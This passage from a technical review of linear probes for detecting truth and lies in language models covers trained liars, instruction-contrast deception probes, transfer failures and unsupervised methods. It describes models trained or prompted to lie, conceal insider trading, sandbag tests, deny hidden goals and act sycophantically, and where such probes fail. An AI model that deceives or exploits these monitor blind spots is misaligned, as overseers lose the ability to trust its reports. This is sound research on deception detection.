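The mixed-fitted probe had about 700 training examples and the ally-fitted probe about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers. More ally trials would not have made the two labels differ, so the number of examples is unlikely to explain the jump from 0.006 to 1.000. Still, the experiment doesn't measure how much of the gain came from separating the labels. The method also requires labelled lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

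A more serious limit is that the prompt explicitly includes the bit, so the mixed-fitted probe could be detecting a copy of the input that the model carries forward. In that case, the probe would not show what the model has inferred for itself.

Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model must infer the bit. For example, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. In an instructed Gemma model, the mixed-fitted probe was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe reads the result of a comparison. But in one of these runs the model lied to only 54.5% of rivals and gave allies the right answer 73.3% of the time, and three attempts to train the behaviour by reinforcement learning failed. So only the stated-bit version produced a reliable liar whose ally-fitted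 probe is almost perfectly inverted.

The direction for a stated bit is not a general truth direction. When Jayabahu applied it unchanged to the inferred bit in a reward-trained Gemma model, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282.

### One frozen probe and fourteen refitted ones

Researchers who want to know how a prompt affects a model's representation of truth often train a new probe for each prompt and compare the scores. A difference between two scores could then come from the activations or from the probes. To separate these possibilities, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of an instruction to lie to rivals, one of which served as a reference. For each of the other 14, Jayabahu used a new probe fitted to that version's ally trials and the same frozen probe fitted to the reference version's ally trials.

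The frozen probe's AUROC for truth on rivals ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000 across wordings, while the refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. On their own, the refitted probes' scores would suggest that some wordings invert the representation of truth. The largest gap came from the strictest wording, which required the model to apply the rule to every rival without exception. With that wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 on rivals and the frozen probe 0.986, although the two were equally accurate about allies, as mentioned earlier.

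How often the model lied does not explain the spread. Two of the wordings led it to lie to rivals 80.3% and 80.5% of the time, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Across 12 pairs of wordings with similar rates of lying, the refitted probes' scores differed by a median of 0.335. The frozen probe's scores differed by a median of 0.025 across the 10 pairs where both wordings had a score.

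The frozen probe did well partly because it was fitted on the reference wording, which happened to be one where an ally-fitted probe reads the truth (rival AUROC 0.998). A probe fitted on the strictest wording and then frozen might have been inverted on many of the others. Jayabahu did not test other reference wordings and recommends reporting frozen and refitted scores side by side.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

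Mallen and colleagues ran an earlier and broader version of this test with "quirky" models, which answer correctly when "Alice" is in the prompt and make systematic errors when "Bob" is. The errors follow rules that a person might plausibly use. For example, Bob judges whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by its longitude, and whether a review is positive by checking if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive ones. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 such datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

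To measure how far a probe trained on Alice's examples tracked the correct answer, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between a low and a high reference score it recovered:

*recovered share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. The floor is the AUROC, scored against the correct answers, of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling when trained in Alice's contexts and tested in Bob's. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap.

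These probes mostly read the truth, whereas the ally-fitted ones read the expected answer, and the choice of layer explains part of the difference. In the quirky models, probes from middle layers usually gave the correct answer in Bob's contexts, while some from later layers followed the model's output. Jayabahu's probes also read the true bit in earlier layers and inverted in later ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest using the earliest layer at which the probe's advantage over guessing is at least 95% of its advantage at the best layer. The rule requires only trusted examples. It would probably have avoided the inversion when the bit was stated, but perhaps not when it had to be inferred. In one run with an inferred bit, the ally-fitted probe scored between 0.374 and 0.551 at every layer sampled.

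The kind of probe mattered less than the layer. In the harder test, logistic regression recovered 68% of the gap and the mean difference 69%. The linear discriminant recovered 60%, the least of the supervised probes, although it gave the right answer in the two-feature example. Logistic regression improved to 75% and the mean difference to 72% when the probes were given contrast pairs, in which the same question is followed once by each possible answer.

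The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. Logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 92% for the hemisphere and review questions but only 40% for science questions, where Bob accepts any answer that appears in the accompanying text. The percentages for capitals and book authors are not very informative, because the models barely learned Bob's errors and the floor was close to the ceiling.

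The probes had access to information about the truth. A probe that Mallen and colleagues trained on correct labels in Bob's own contexts recovered 98% of the gap. The mixed-fitted probes in the game likewise decoded the bit once their training data included correct labels from rival trials.

### Right answers that the model rejects

A probe can also track the model's opinion of an answer, even when every label is correct. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models with up to 14 billion parameters answer questions about mathematics and film actors, eight times each. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each, saved the activation at the end of each answer, and then asked the model whether it believed that answer was correct. Lu kept only the questions where the model was confident in both judgements.

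The disagreement cases are right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses, such as 197 for 14 × 14. A probe for correctness should score the rejected right answers higher than the endorsed wrong ones. Lu took the mean difference between right and wrong answers in one subject and used it to score answers in the other. In all eight combinations of model and transfer direction, the endorsed wrong answers scored higher.

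Lu also derives when this should happen for a similar probe, the difference in activations between right answers the model endorses and wrong ones it rejects. If correctness and self-judgement each have a direction in the activations, the probe's direction is the sum of the two. When the two disagree, the feature with the larger squared effect determines the ranking. This is the same comparison, *a² − b²*, as in the two-feature example, which used the supervisor's verdict instead of the model's.

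Whether this is a failure depends on what the probe is for. Catching the model's mistakes requires a probe that tracks correctness, but a probe that follows the model's own judgement is better suited to reporting that judgement honestly. The test doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use, because its questions were chosen to be ones the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

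### Probes trained on instructions to lie

Some researchers train deception probes on contrasting instructions instead of true and false statements. *Representation Engineering* describes the general method, in which the model processes the same response under two opposite instructions and researchers record its activations at each response token. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method in 2025 to build probes for strategic deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues studied how these probes depend on the instructions.

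The default honest prompt is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the deceptive prompt replaces "an honest" with "a deceptive". The researcher inserts the same prewritten response after both prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about the blue whale. Logistic regression then learns to predict from the activations which prompt came before the response. Natarajan and colleagues leave out the last five tokens of each response so that the probe can't use the part of the sentence that makes it true or false.

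With this contrast, a probe cannot learn "this is false" from the labels. Suppose 30% of the responses are false. Under the honest prompt, every response is labeled "not deceptive", which matches the 70% that are true. Under the deceptive prompt, every response is labeled "deceptive", which matches the 30% that are false. Averaged over the two prompts, the labels match whether the response is true or false half the time, and Jayabahu shows that this holds whatever the share of false responses. The labels fit "the model was told to deceive" perfectly, and they also fit "the model intends to deceive" if the instruction produces that intention.

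If the model writes its own answers, "told to lie" and "lies" can become hard to separate. Let *d_h* be the share of answers that are lies under the honest instruction and *d_d* the share under the deceptive one. With equal numbers of each, the two labels agree on a share of

*½ [(1 − d_h) + d_d]*

of the answers. A model that obeys both instructions has *d_h* = 0 and *d_d* = 1, so the labels agree everywhere. In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied to rivals 11.8% of the time under one instruction and 68.8% under the other, which gives an agreement of 78.5%.

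When a model sometimes disobeys an instruction to lie, researchers can test whether a probe's score tracks actual lying. Jayabahu trained instruction probes for Gemma-2-9B on four wordings and applied them to a fifth, looking only at rival trials where the instruction was to lie. Two of the wordings produced enough disobedient answers to analyse. At the final layer, the AUROC for ranking actual lies above disobedient truths was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other, so whether the probe's score rose or fell with actual lying depended on the wording.

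Natarajan and colleagues reply that the probes are meant to detect intent, not false content. In their analysis of 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the set of facts in the responses explained 2.5%. They take this as evidence that the probes learn patterns of intent that don't depend on the subject. But a probe that detected only the instruction would also depend heavily on the prompts, since only the prompts differ between its two classes.

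The probes' success on very different material is stronger evidence in their favour. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the original probes scored above 0.96 on scenarios in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a test. A probe that had only memorised the wording of two prompts would be unlikely to do that. However, in a passage that Jayabahu quotes, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concede that their probe partly responds to whether a scenario has to do with deception at all.

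The default probe did much worse on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. On MASK's questions about known facts, the probe's AUROC in Gemma 2 9B was 0.374, which means it tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one scenario, the model is a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about the 737 MAX's software problems before the crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged harmless fiction as deceptive.

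The result depended on the contrast used to train the probe. A probe trained on prompts about lying under pressure scored 0.697 on the same MASK questions, although Natarajan and colleagues chose it after seeing how all the probes scored on those questions. They also generated test scenarios for 16 types of deception. For 12 of them, the probe designed for that type beat the default probe. But these scenarios again prompted the model to deceive, so they can't show whether a probe detects the intention to deceive or the instruction to do so.

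Uninstructed lies are a better test. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that scored 0.90 to 1.00 on instructed lies but only 0.53 to 0.72 on uninstructed ones, though they caution that the lies it missed were subtle. More varied training data and a non-linear probe may help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 0.995 for separating two models' identical denials of a hidden goal, which were true for one model and a lie for the other.

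## Whether truth probes trained on different data find one direction

If a language model represents truth along a single direction, a probe fitted on statements about cities should also work on arithmetic, and probes fitted separately on each subject should point the same way. Researchers have tested this on many kinds of data since 2023. Some found a direction that carries over to new subjects, while others found directions with almost nothing in common. Researchers don't all mean the same thing by "true", which explains part of the conflict, and they also disagree about what a failed transfer proves.

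### Early evidence for a shared direction

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and tested them on translations such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, the probes labelled more than 95% of the translations correctly, whichever fitting rule Marks and Tegmark used. Shared wording can't explain this, since *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier with access only to the words got 49% of the translations right after training on the comparisons, against 97% for the published probes.

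Transfer was much worse between two datasets that look almost alike. A probe trained only on "larger" comparisons labelled 7% of the "smaller" ones correctly in the 13B model and 55% in the 70B model. The words-only classifier got every "smaller" comparison wrong, presumably because a comparison that starts with a large number is usually true with "larger" and usually false with "smaller". The 13B model's probe may have learned the same pattern.

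Probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones in a similar way. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained this with two directions. In their account, the activation of a statement is roughly

*h = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P*

where *μ* is the average activation, *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction *t_G* separates true from false in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction *t_P* also separates them, but with opposite signs in affirmative and negated statements.

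A probe fitted on affirmative statements will therefore find *t_G + t_P*, and one fitted on negated statements will find *t_G − t_P*. If *t_G* and *t_P* are perpendicular and have lengths *G* and *P*, the cosine similarity between the two probes is

*(G² − P²) / (G² + P²)*

With *G* = 1 and *P* = 2, the cosine is −0.6, and the affirmative probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. This repeats the two-feature example, with *t_P* in place of the supervisor's verdict. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels *t_P* and leaves *t_G*, which separates true from false in both kinds of statement.

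*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on this idea. A least-squares fit to the truth labels gives a truth direction, and logistic regression gives a second direction that detects whether a statement is negated. The classifier combines the scores from the two directions. Bürger and colleagues report 94% accuracy on simple statements in models from several families. The classifier reached 95% on lies that a model told in more realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression.

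Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show one way a model could come to represent truth along a shared direction. They reproduced such a direction in a one-layer toy model trained on texts where true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The model could predict text better by tracking which kind of text it was in. This doesn't establish that large models learn a truth direction the same way.

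### Probes for correct answers

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen 2.5 7B questions instead of statements. The questions came from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. They used a language model to label each answer correct or incorrect, then trained a probe to predict that label from Qwen's activation at the end of the answer.

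Azizian and colleagues found that probes transferred among three sets of factual questions but mostly failed to transfer between factual questions, biology and mathematics. The cosine similarity between two probes was usually below 0.5, but it exceeded 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two of the sets between which probes transferred well. Across all pairs, cosine similarity and transfer correlated at 0.59. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most components to zero. Most pairs of these probes shared less than 15% of their non-zero components. The researchers conclude that models have several geometries of truth, which depend on the task and cannot be reconciled.

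Some of these cosines are too large for the directions to be called orthogonal. In 3,584 dimensions, a cosine of 0.4 would indicate considerable overlap. The sparse probes are also weak evidence, because when several components carry the same information, the penalty tends to keep only one or a few of them. Two probes for the same concept can therefore use different components.

The failures of transfer are harder to dismiss. When Azizian and colleagues trained a linear probe on six tasks and tested it on a seventh, it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh task. A more complex classifier, with 16 small networks and a way to choose between them, did no better than the linear probe. Azizian and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds, aiming to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on a new task. The most cautious method accepted only 9% of wrong answers on average, but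 it also accepted only 24% of right ones.

But these probes targeted correct answers, whereas Marks and Tegmark defined truth as a property of statements and explicitly excluded correct question answering. A probe for correct answers has to detect the model's own mistakes, and a model that makes a calculation error may not represent the result as wrong anywhere. The probe can then succeed only by detecting signs that an error is likely, such as low confidence or a difficult question. These signs may well differ between biology and arithmetic, even in a model with a single direction for the truth of statements.

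### Capability, layer and difficulty

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suggest that some failures come from the model and not from the probe. For each of six topics, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. A pass required only an AUROC above 0.5. The probes passed on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. They also replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Probes then scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 in the trained model, so whatever the probes detected came from the model's training.

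Bao and colleagues also found that probes trained on statements worked to some extent on exam questions, trivia and questions about a passage. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B produced 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55.3% of all the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. This means it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers but only 7% of the right ones. The truth of statements and the correctness of answers therefore overlap in this model, although the probe missed most of the wrong answers.

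Whether a probe generalizes also depends on the layer it is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified new statements of that kind almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false negated statements as more likely to be true than true ones. By the middle layers, the probes classified both kinds well.

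Poulis and colleagues compared the two directions from *Truth is Universal* over the same layers. At layer 7, *t_P* accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and *t_G* for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers *t_G* accounted for more than *t_P*. By the formula above, the cosine between affirmative and negated probes should therefore go from negative through zero to positive. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in plots of LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions separating true from false statements were opposite for affirmative and negated statements in early layers, then at right angles, and finally the same. The two-dimensional structure may therefore be a stage of the model's processing rather than its final representation of truth.

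Poulis and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by keeping the subject fixed and increasing the number of steps needed to check a statement. Probes transferred well between single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts joined by "and", but failed on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Even probes trained on the lists themselves did worse once the list had three cities, whereas with two cities the model could simply check both.

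Probes showed a similar decline on arithmetic. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. But a probe trained on sums with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple facts about cities. So changing the subject lowered scores less than going from two cities to five, at least in the layer examined.

These results don't show that "true" becomes a different concept in harder statements. The model may not have worked out the answer by the final token, which would leave little for the probe to detect. But this can't fully explain the results for the lists of five, because a new probe did much better on the same activations. As Poulis and colleagues acknowledge, that probe could be using a feature that merely correlates with truth in that dataset. Length is another potential confound, because harder statements are longer.

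The direction also changed when Poulis and colleagues added "Is the following correct?" before a fact and "Answer:" after it. The new probe was almost perpendicular to the old one. With the question but without "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the original. One possible explanation is that the probe at "Answer:" partly detects the model's upcoming "yes" or "no", though they did not analyse the model's answers. This would not explain the whole change, because a meaningless sentence in place of the question also moved the direction, although less.

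*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes for medical questions failed under negation and when the questions came from another source, but mostly still worked when the register changed.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides can be right because a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that do so in only one, and many in between. A probe trained on one domain will usually find a mixture of these directions.

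They wrote statements of five kinds, most of them with the help of a language model:

- Definitional: "A triangle has three sides".
- Empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level".
- Logical: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C".
- Fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor".
- Ethical: a short description of an action and a verdict on whether it is wrong.

They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama-3.3-70B a science question without context, then asked it again with a biography in which the user claims expertise and prefers a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. In the matching honest example, the user prefers the model's original answer, and the model repeats it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell the two apart by detecting agreement.

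In expectation-inverted lying, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie.

Probes trained on any of the five kinds of statement transferred well to the other four. For example, a definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. These probes also worked on most existing tests of deception, but scored only about 0.55 on the two new kinds of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. But a single linear probe trained on all the domains did well on each, about as well as the best individual probe.

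The labels show why this combined probe is not simply a truth probe.

| Data | What counts as honest | Does "true" fit? | Does "what the user expects" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of truth | The true statement or correct verdict | Yes | Yes |
| Expectation-inverted | The false statement | No, it is reversed | Yes |
| Sycophantic | The model's original answer | Mostly | No, the model agrees with the user either way |

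A probe that tracked only truth would score near 0 on the expectation-inverted data, and one that tracked the user's expectations would score near 1. The score of about 0.55 matches neither. The combined probe succeeds on data where neither concept fits all the labels. The concept that fits best is probably something like "does not mislead the user". That may be the right target for detecting lies, but it is not the concept Marks and Tegmark were looking for.

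In the sycophantic examples, Ying and colleagues treat the model's first answer as its belief and its second as a lie. But the model may sometimes have changed its estimate, since the user claims to be an expert and the model switched less often when it had been more confident. Its second answer would then be wrong but honest, and a probe for the model's belief should not flag it as a lie. Restricting the data to cases where the model's first answer was confident or correct doesn't rule this out.

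### When ordinary cosine misleads

Ordinary cosine similarity between probes did not predict which ones would transfer. It was close to zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs with excellent transfer. Ying and colleagues explain that the activations vary substantially along fewer than 100 of their 8,192 dimensions. A probe's components along the other dimensions hardly affect its scores but count fully in the cosine.

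They propose Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead. For two probes *w_A* and *w_B*, it is

*(w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))*

where *Σ* is the covariance matrix of the test data. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data.

Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated components, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, and the probes are *w_A* = (1, 3) and *w_B* = (1, −3). The probes give similar scores because they differ only in their weight on the second component, which barely varies. For example, an activation of (2, 0.1) scores 2.3 on *w_A* and 1.7 on *w_B*. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, but the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights the components by their variances of 4 and 0.01, is (4 − 0.09)/(4 + 0.09) ≈ 0.96. Reversing the sign of *w_B* changes these values to 0.8 and −0.96, so the ordinary cosine can also be high for probes that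 give nearly opposite scores.

For each pair of domains, Ying and colleagues compared a probe trained on one with a probe trained on the other. In a linear fit, the Mahalanobis cosine between the probes explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A follow-up paper, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), reported R² values above 0.93 in three models and on other subjects, such as sentiment and the gender of authors. The R² for ordinary cosine was as low as 0.06.

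The follow-up also derives the relationship. Let *s* be the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. If the scores follow bell curves and the classes are of equal size, then

*AUROC = Φ(s/√2)*

where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. When the new domain's own probe separates its classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine with that probe is close to *s/√(4 + s²)*. For *s* = 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the cosine 0.45. For *s* = 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. The two curves bend in a similar way, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

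The measure is better at describing transfer than explaining it, because a probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of a very accurate probe will be accurate too. Computing the measure also requires labelled data from the new domain to train the reference probe. The relationship is weaker (R² of 0.79) when the reference probe is a mean difference.

Still, the result undermines one argument for separate concepts, because two truth probes can be almost perpendicular by ordinary cosine and give nearly the same scores. So the cosine of −0.003 that Sturgeon and colleagues found for historical characters doesn't by itself show separate concepts. The objection doesn't apply to the failed transfers that Azizian and colleagues measured, since those don't depend on the choice of cosine.

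### Removing directions in stages

To show that general and specific directions exist side by side, Ying and colleagues used a two-stage procedure. In the first stage, they train a probe on all domains and scale its direction to a vector *v* of length 1. They then remove that direction from every activation:

*h′ = h − (v · h) v*

For example, if *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (2, 1), then *v · h* = 2 and *h′* = (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0 on the old probe. A new probe trained on the changed activations must use a direction perpendicular to the first. Repeating this gives a series of general directions. The first had an accuracy of 0.85 on logical statements and up to 1.00 on other domains, and the next few also worked across domains.

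They then remove directions that only some of the domains share. In the second stage, they train probes on one domain at a time, using what is left of the activations. These probes are accurate in their own domain and near chance in most others. Normal training on a single domain doesn't isolate domain-specific directions, because the probe can also use the general ones.

A second experiment used LEACE, a method that changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from predicting a chosen label. Ying and colleagues erased one kind of truth, such as fictional truth, and trained new probes for the other kinds. Before the erasure, such probes had transferred almost perfectly between domains. Afterwards, they were still perfect in their own domains, but they transferred to some domains and failed completely on others. The researchers fitted this pattern with a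 simplified model in which any group of domains can share some directions. In the best fit, directions shared by three to six domains had the largest role.

### From different probes to different concepts

Ying and colleagues argue that a failure to transfer doesn't prove that probes represent different concepts. Negation supports this. In the example with *G* = 1 and *P* = 2, a probe trained on affirmative statements gets negated ones backwards, even though one direction separates true from false in both. The probe didn't learn that direction because the other feature was stronger in its training data.

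However, a combined probe that works everywhere doesn't prove that the domains share a direction. Suppose true and false statements about biology have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and those about arithmetic have (0, 1) and (0, −1). The model represents the two kinds of truth on separate axes. A probe with direction (1, 1), the sum of a biology detector and an arithmetic detector, still scores 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one.

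Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven of their tasks. It did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than each probe on its own task. They took this as evidence that the directions are independent, but it is also consistent with a general direction, which is what Ying and colleagues inferred from the success of a combined probe.

A better test is to leave a domain out of the training data. If a probe has found a shared direction rather than a sum of specialised detectors, it should still work on that domain. Azizian and colleagues ran this test on probes for answer correctness and found large drops in performance. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported more encouraging results in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. Probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, but training on more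 than 40 diverse datasets made them much more robust. The combined probe succeeded on the two unusual kinds of lying because it was trained on those domains. Ying and colleagues warn that a new type of deception could evade even a broadly trained probe.

A probe can also transfer between datasets because they share some feature other than truth. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies about other subjects, in all six combinations. But all the lies followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. The five kinds of truth are more varied, but four of them use the same request for a fact and have false versions written by a language model. If those false versions sound less plausible than the true ones, a probe that detects plausibility could transfer among these four kinds too.

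### Before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on four kinds of truth, without the ethical statements, had an AUROC of 0.74 for sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for 70B and 0.59 for 8B. Post-training seems to have moved sycophantic answers further from other falsehoods in activation space.

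Ying and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison shows only that the two changes occur together. The change in behaviour might also have caused the change in representation. In the Qwen models, the decline appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily, so it depends partly on how one fits the probe. Even in the base models, 0.74 is far below the probes' performance on ordinary statements.

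### Whether the model uses the general direction

Probes can detect a direction that plays no part in the model's answers. To test this, Ying and colleagues took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then steered Llama 8B at layer 15 and measured the change in

*log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)*

On average, the domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05, which increased the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduced those odds by about 7%. The domain-specific directions that were effective mostly made the wrong answer less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable, but it raised the wrong one more. These effects are small, and they changed the model's confidence more than its choice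 of answer.

Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. The general direction may be a sum of specific ones, with only the specific ones affecting the model's answers. Or the test may have favoured directions for factual truth, because all the questions were factual and the general direction also contained information about sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, which supports the second explanation. A test with both sycophantic and factual questions would help decide between them.

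## Why methods without labels find the most salient feature

Supervised probes can learn a supervisor's mistakes, or any other concept that happens to fit the labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes a method meant to find truth in a model without using labels. "Yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to a clear question, so if a model represents truth, something in its activations should take opposite values for the two answers. A method that looks for this pattern has no human judgments to imitate, but it still has to select one of the many concepts that fit.

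### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) first turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both, and the researcher saves the activation at the last token of each.

The two activations differ partly because the texts end in different words and partly because one text is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for the "No" activations. A feature that depends only on the final word is constant within each group, so the subtraction cancels it. The difference in truth remains because each group contains both true and false texts.

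A linear probe then converts each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true. Let *p⁺* be the probability for the "Yes" text and *p⁻* the one for the "No" text. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

*[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²*

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards 0. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and 1 and 0 give zero.

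For a new question, the probe averages *p⁺* and *1 − p⁻* and compares the result with 0.5. But the loss stays the same if *p⁺* and *p⁻* are swapped in every pair, so training can't determine which side of 0.5 means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities against the correct labels and reported the better score. They also describe how conjunctions could in principle identify the "true" side without labels.

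Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Prompting reached 67.2% after a correction that balanced the two answers, and logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also began the prompt with wrongly answered questions. In the model UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of prompting from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They caution that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the drop may come from the unusual prompt rather than its false answers.

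### Other features that satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to have this consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not favour truth over any other way of answering the questions. Let *g* be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as 1 if the supervisor would answer "yes" and 0 otherwise. Now take a probe with *p⁺ = g* and *p⁻ = 1 − g*. Its two loss terms are

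- consistency: *[g − (1 − (1 − g))]² = [g − g]² = 0*
- confidence: *min(g, 1 − g)² = 0*, because either *g* or *1 − g* is 0

The loss is zero, the lowest possible value, and the probe answers every question as *g* does. For the question "Are male platypuses venomous?", a truth probe would give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0. If a supervisor thinks no mammal is venomous, a probe for the supervisor's verdict would give the "Yes" text 0 and the "No" text 1. Both probes are perfectly consistent and confident.

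A second theorem covers probes with imperfect scores. Replacing *p⁺* and *p⁻* with *1 − p⁺* and *1 − p⁻* on any set of questions only changes the sign of *p⁺ + p⁻ − 1*. The consistency term squares this quantity, so it stays the same. The confidence term also stays the same if it is made symmetric, accepting probabilities near 1 as well as near 0. By choosing which answers to reverse, one can therefore turn any probe into any other classifier without changing its loss.

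The theorems don't show that training will find these probes. CCS normally uses a linear probe, so it can find a concept only if the activations for the two completions have opposite values along some direction. But Farquhar and colleagues expect models to have many such directions, since predicting text from the internet requires some representation of what different cultures, political groups and famous people believe.

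### A probe that reports Alice's opinion

To test which feature CCS finds, Farquhar and colleagues added a character's opinion to film reviews. They introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave the review and stated that Alice thinks it is positive or negative, choosing her opinion at random. They then asked for the model's own view and formed a contrast pair by ending one copy of the prompt with "positive" and the other with "negative".

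In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, CCS probes classified ordinary reviews well. When Alice was in the prompt, the probes predicted her opinion accurately, and their output depended little on the review. Two other methods that don't use labels, principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the direction along which data vary most) and a clustering algorithm, did the same. Logistic regression trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the review's sentiment could still be read from the model's activations.

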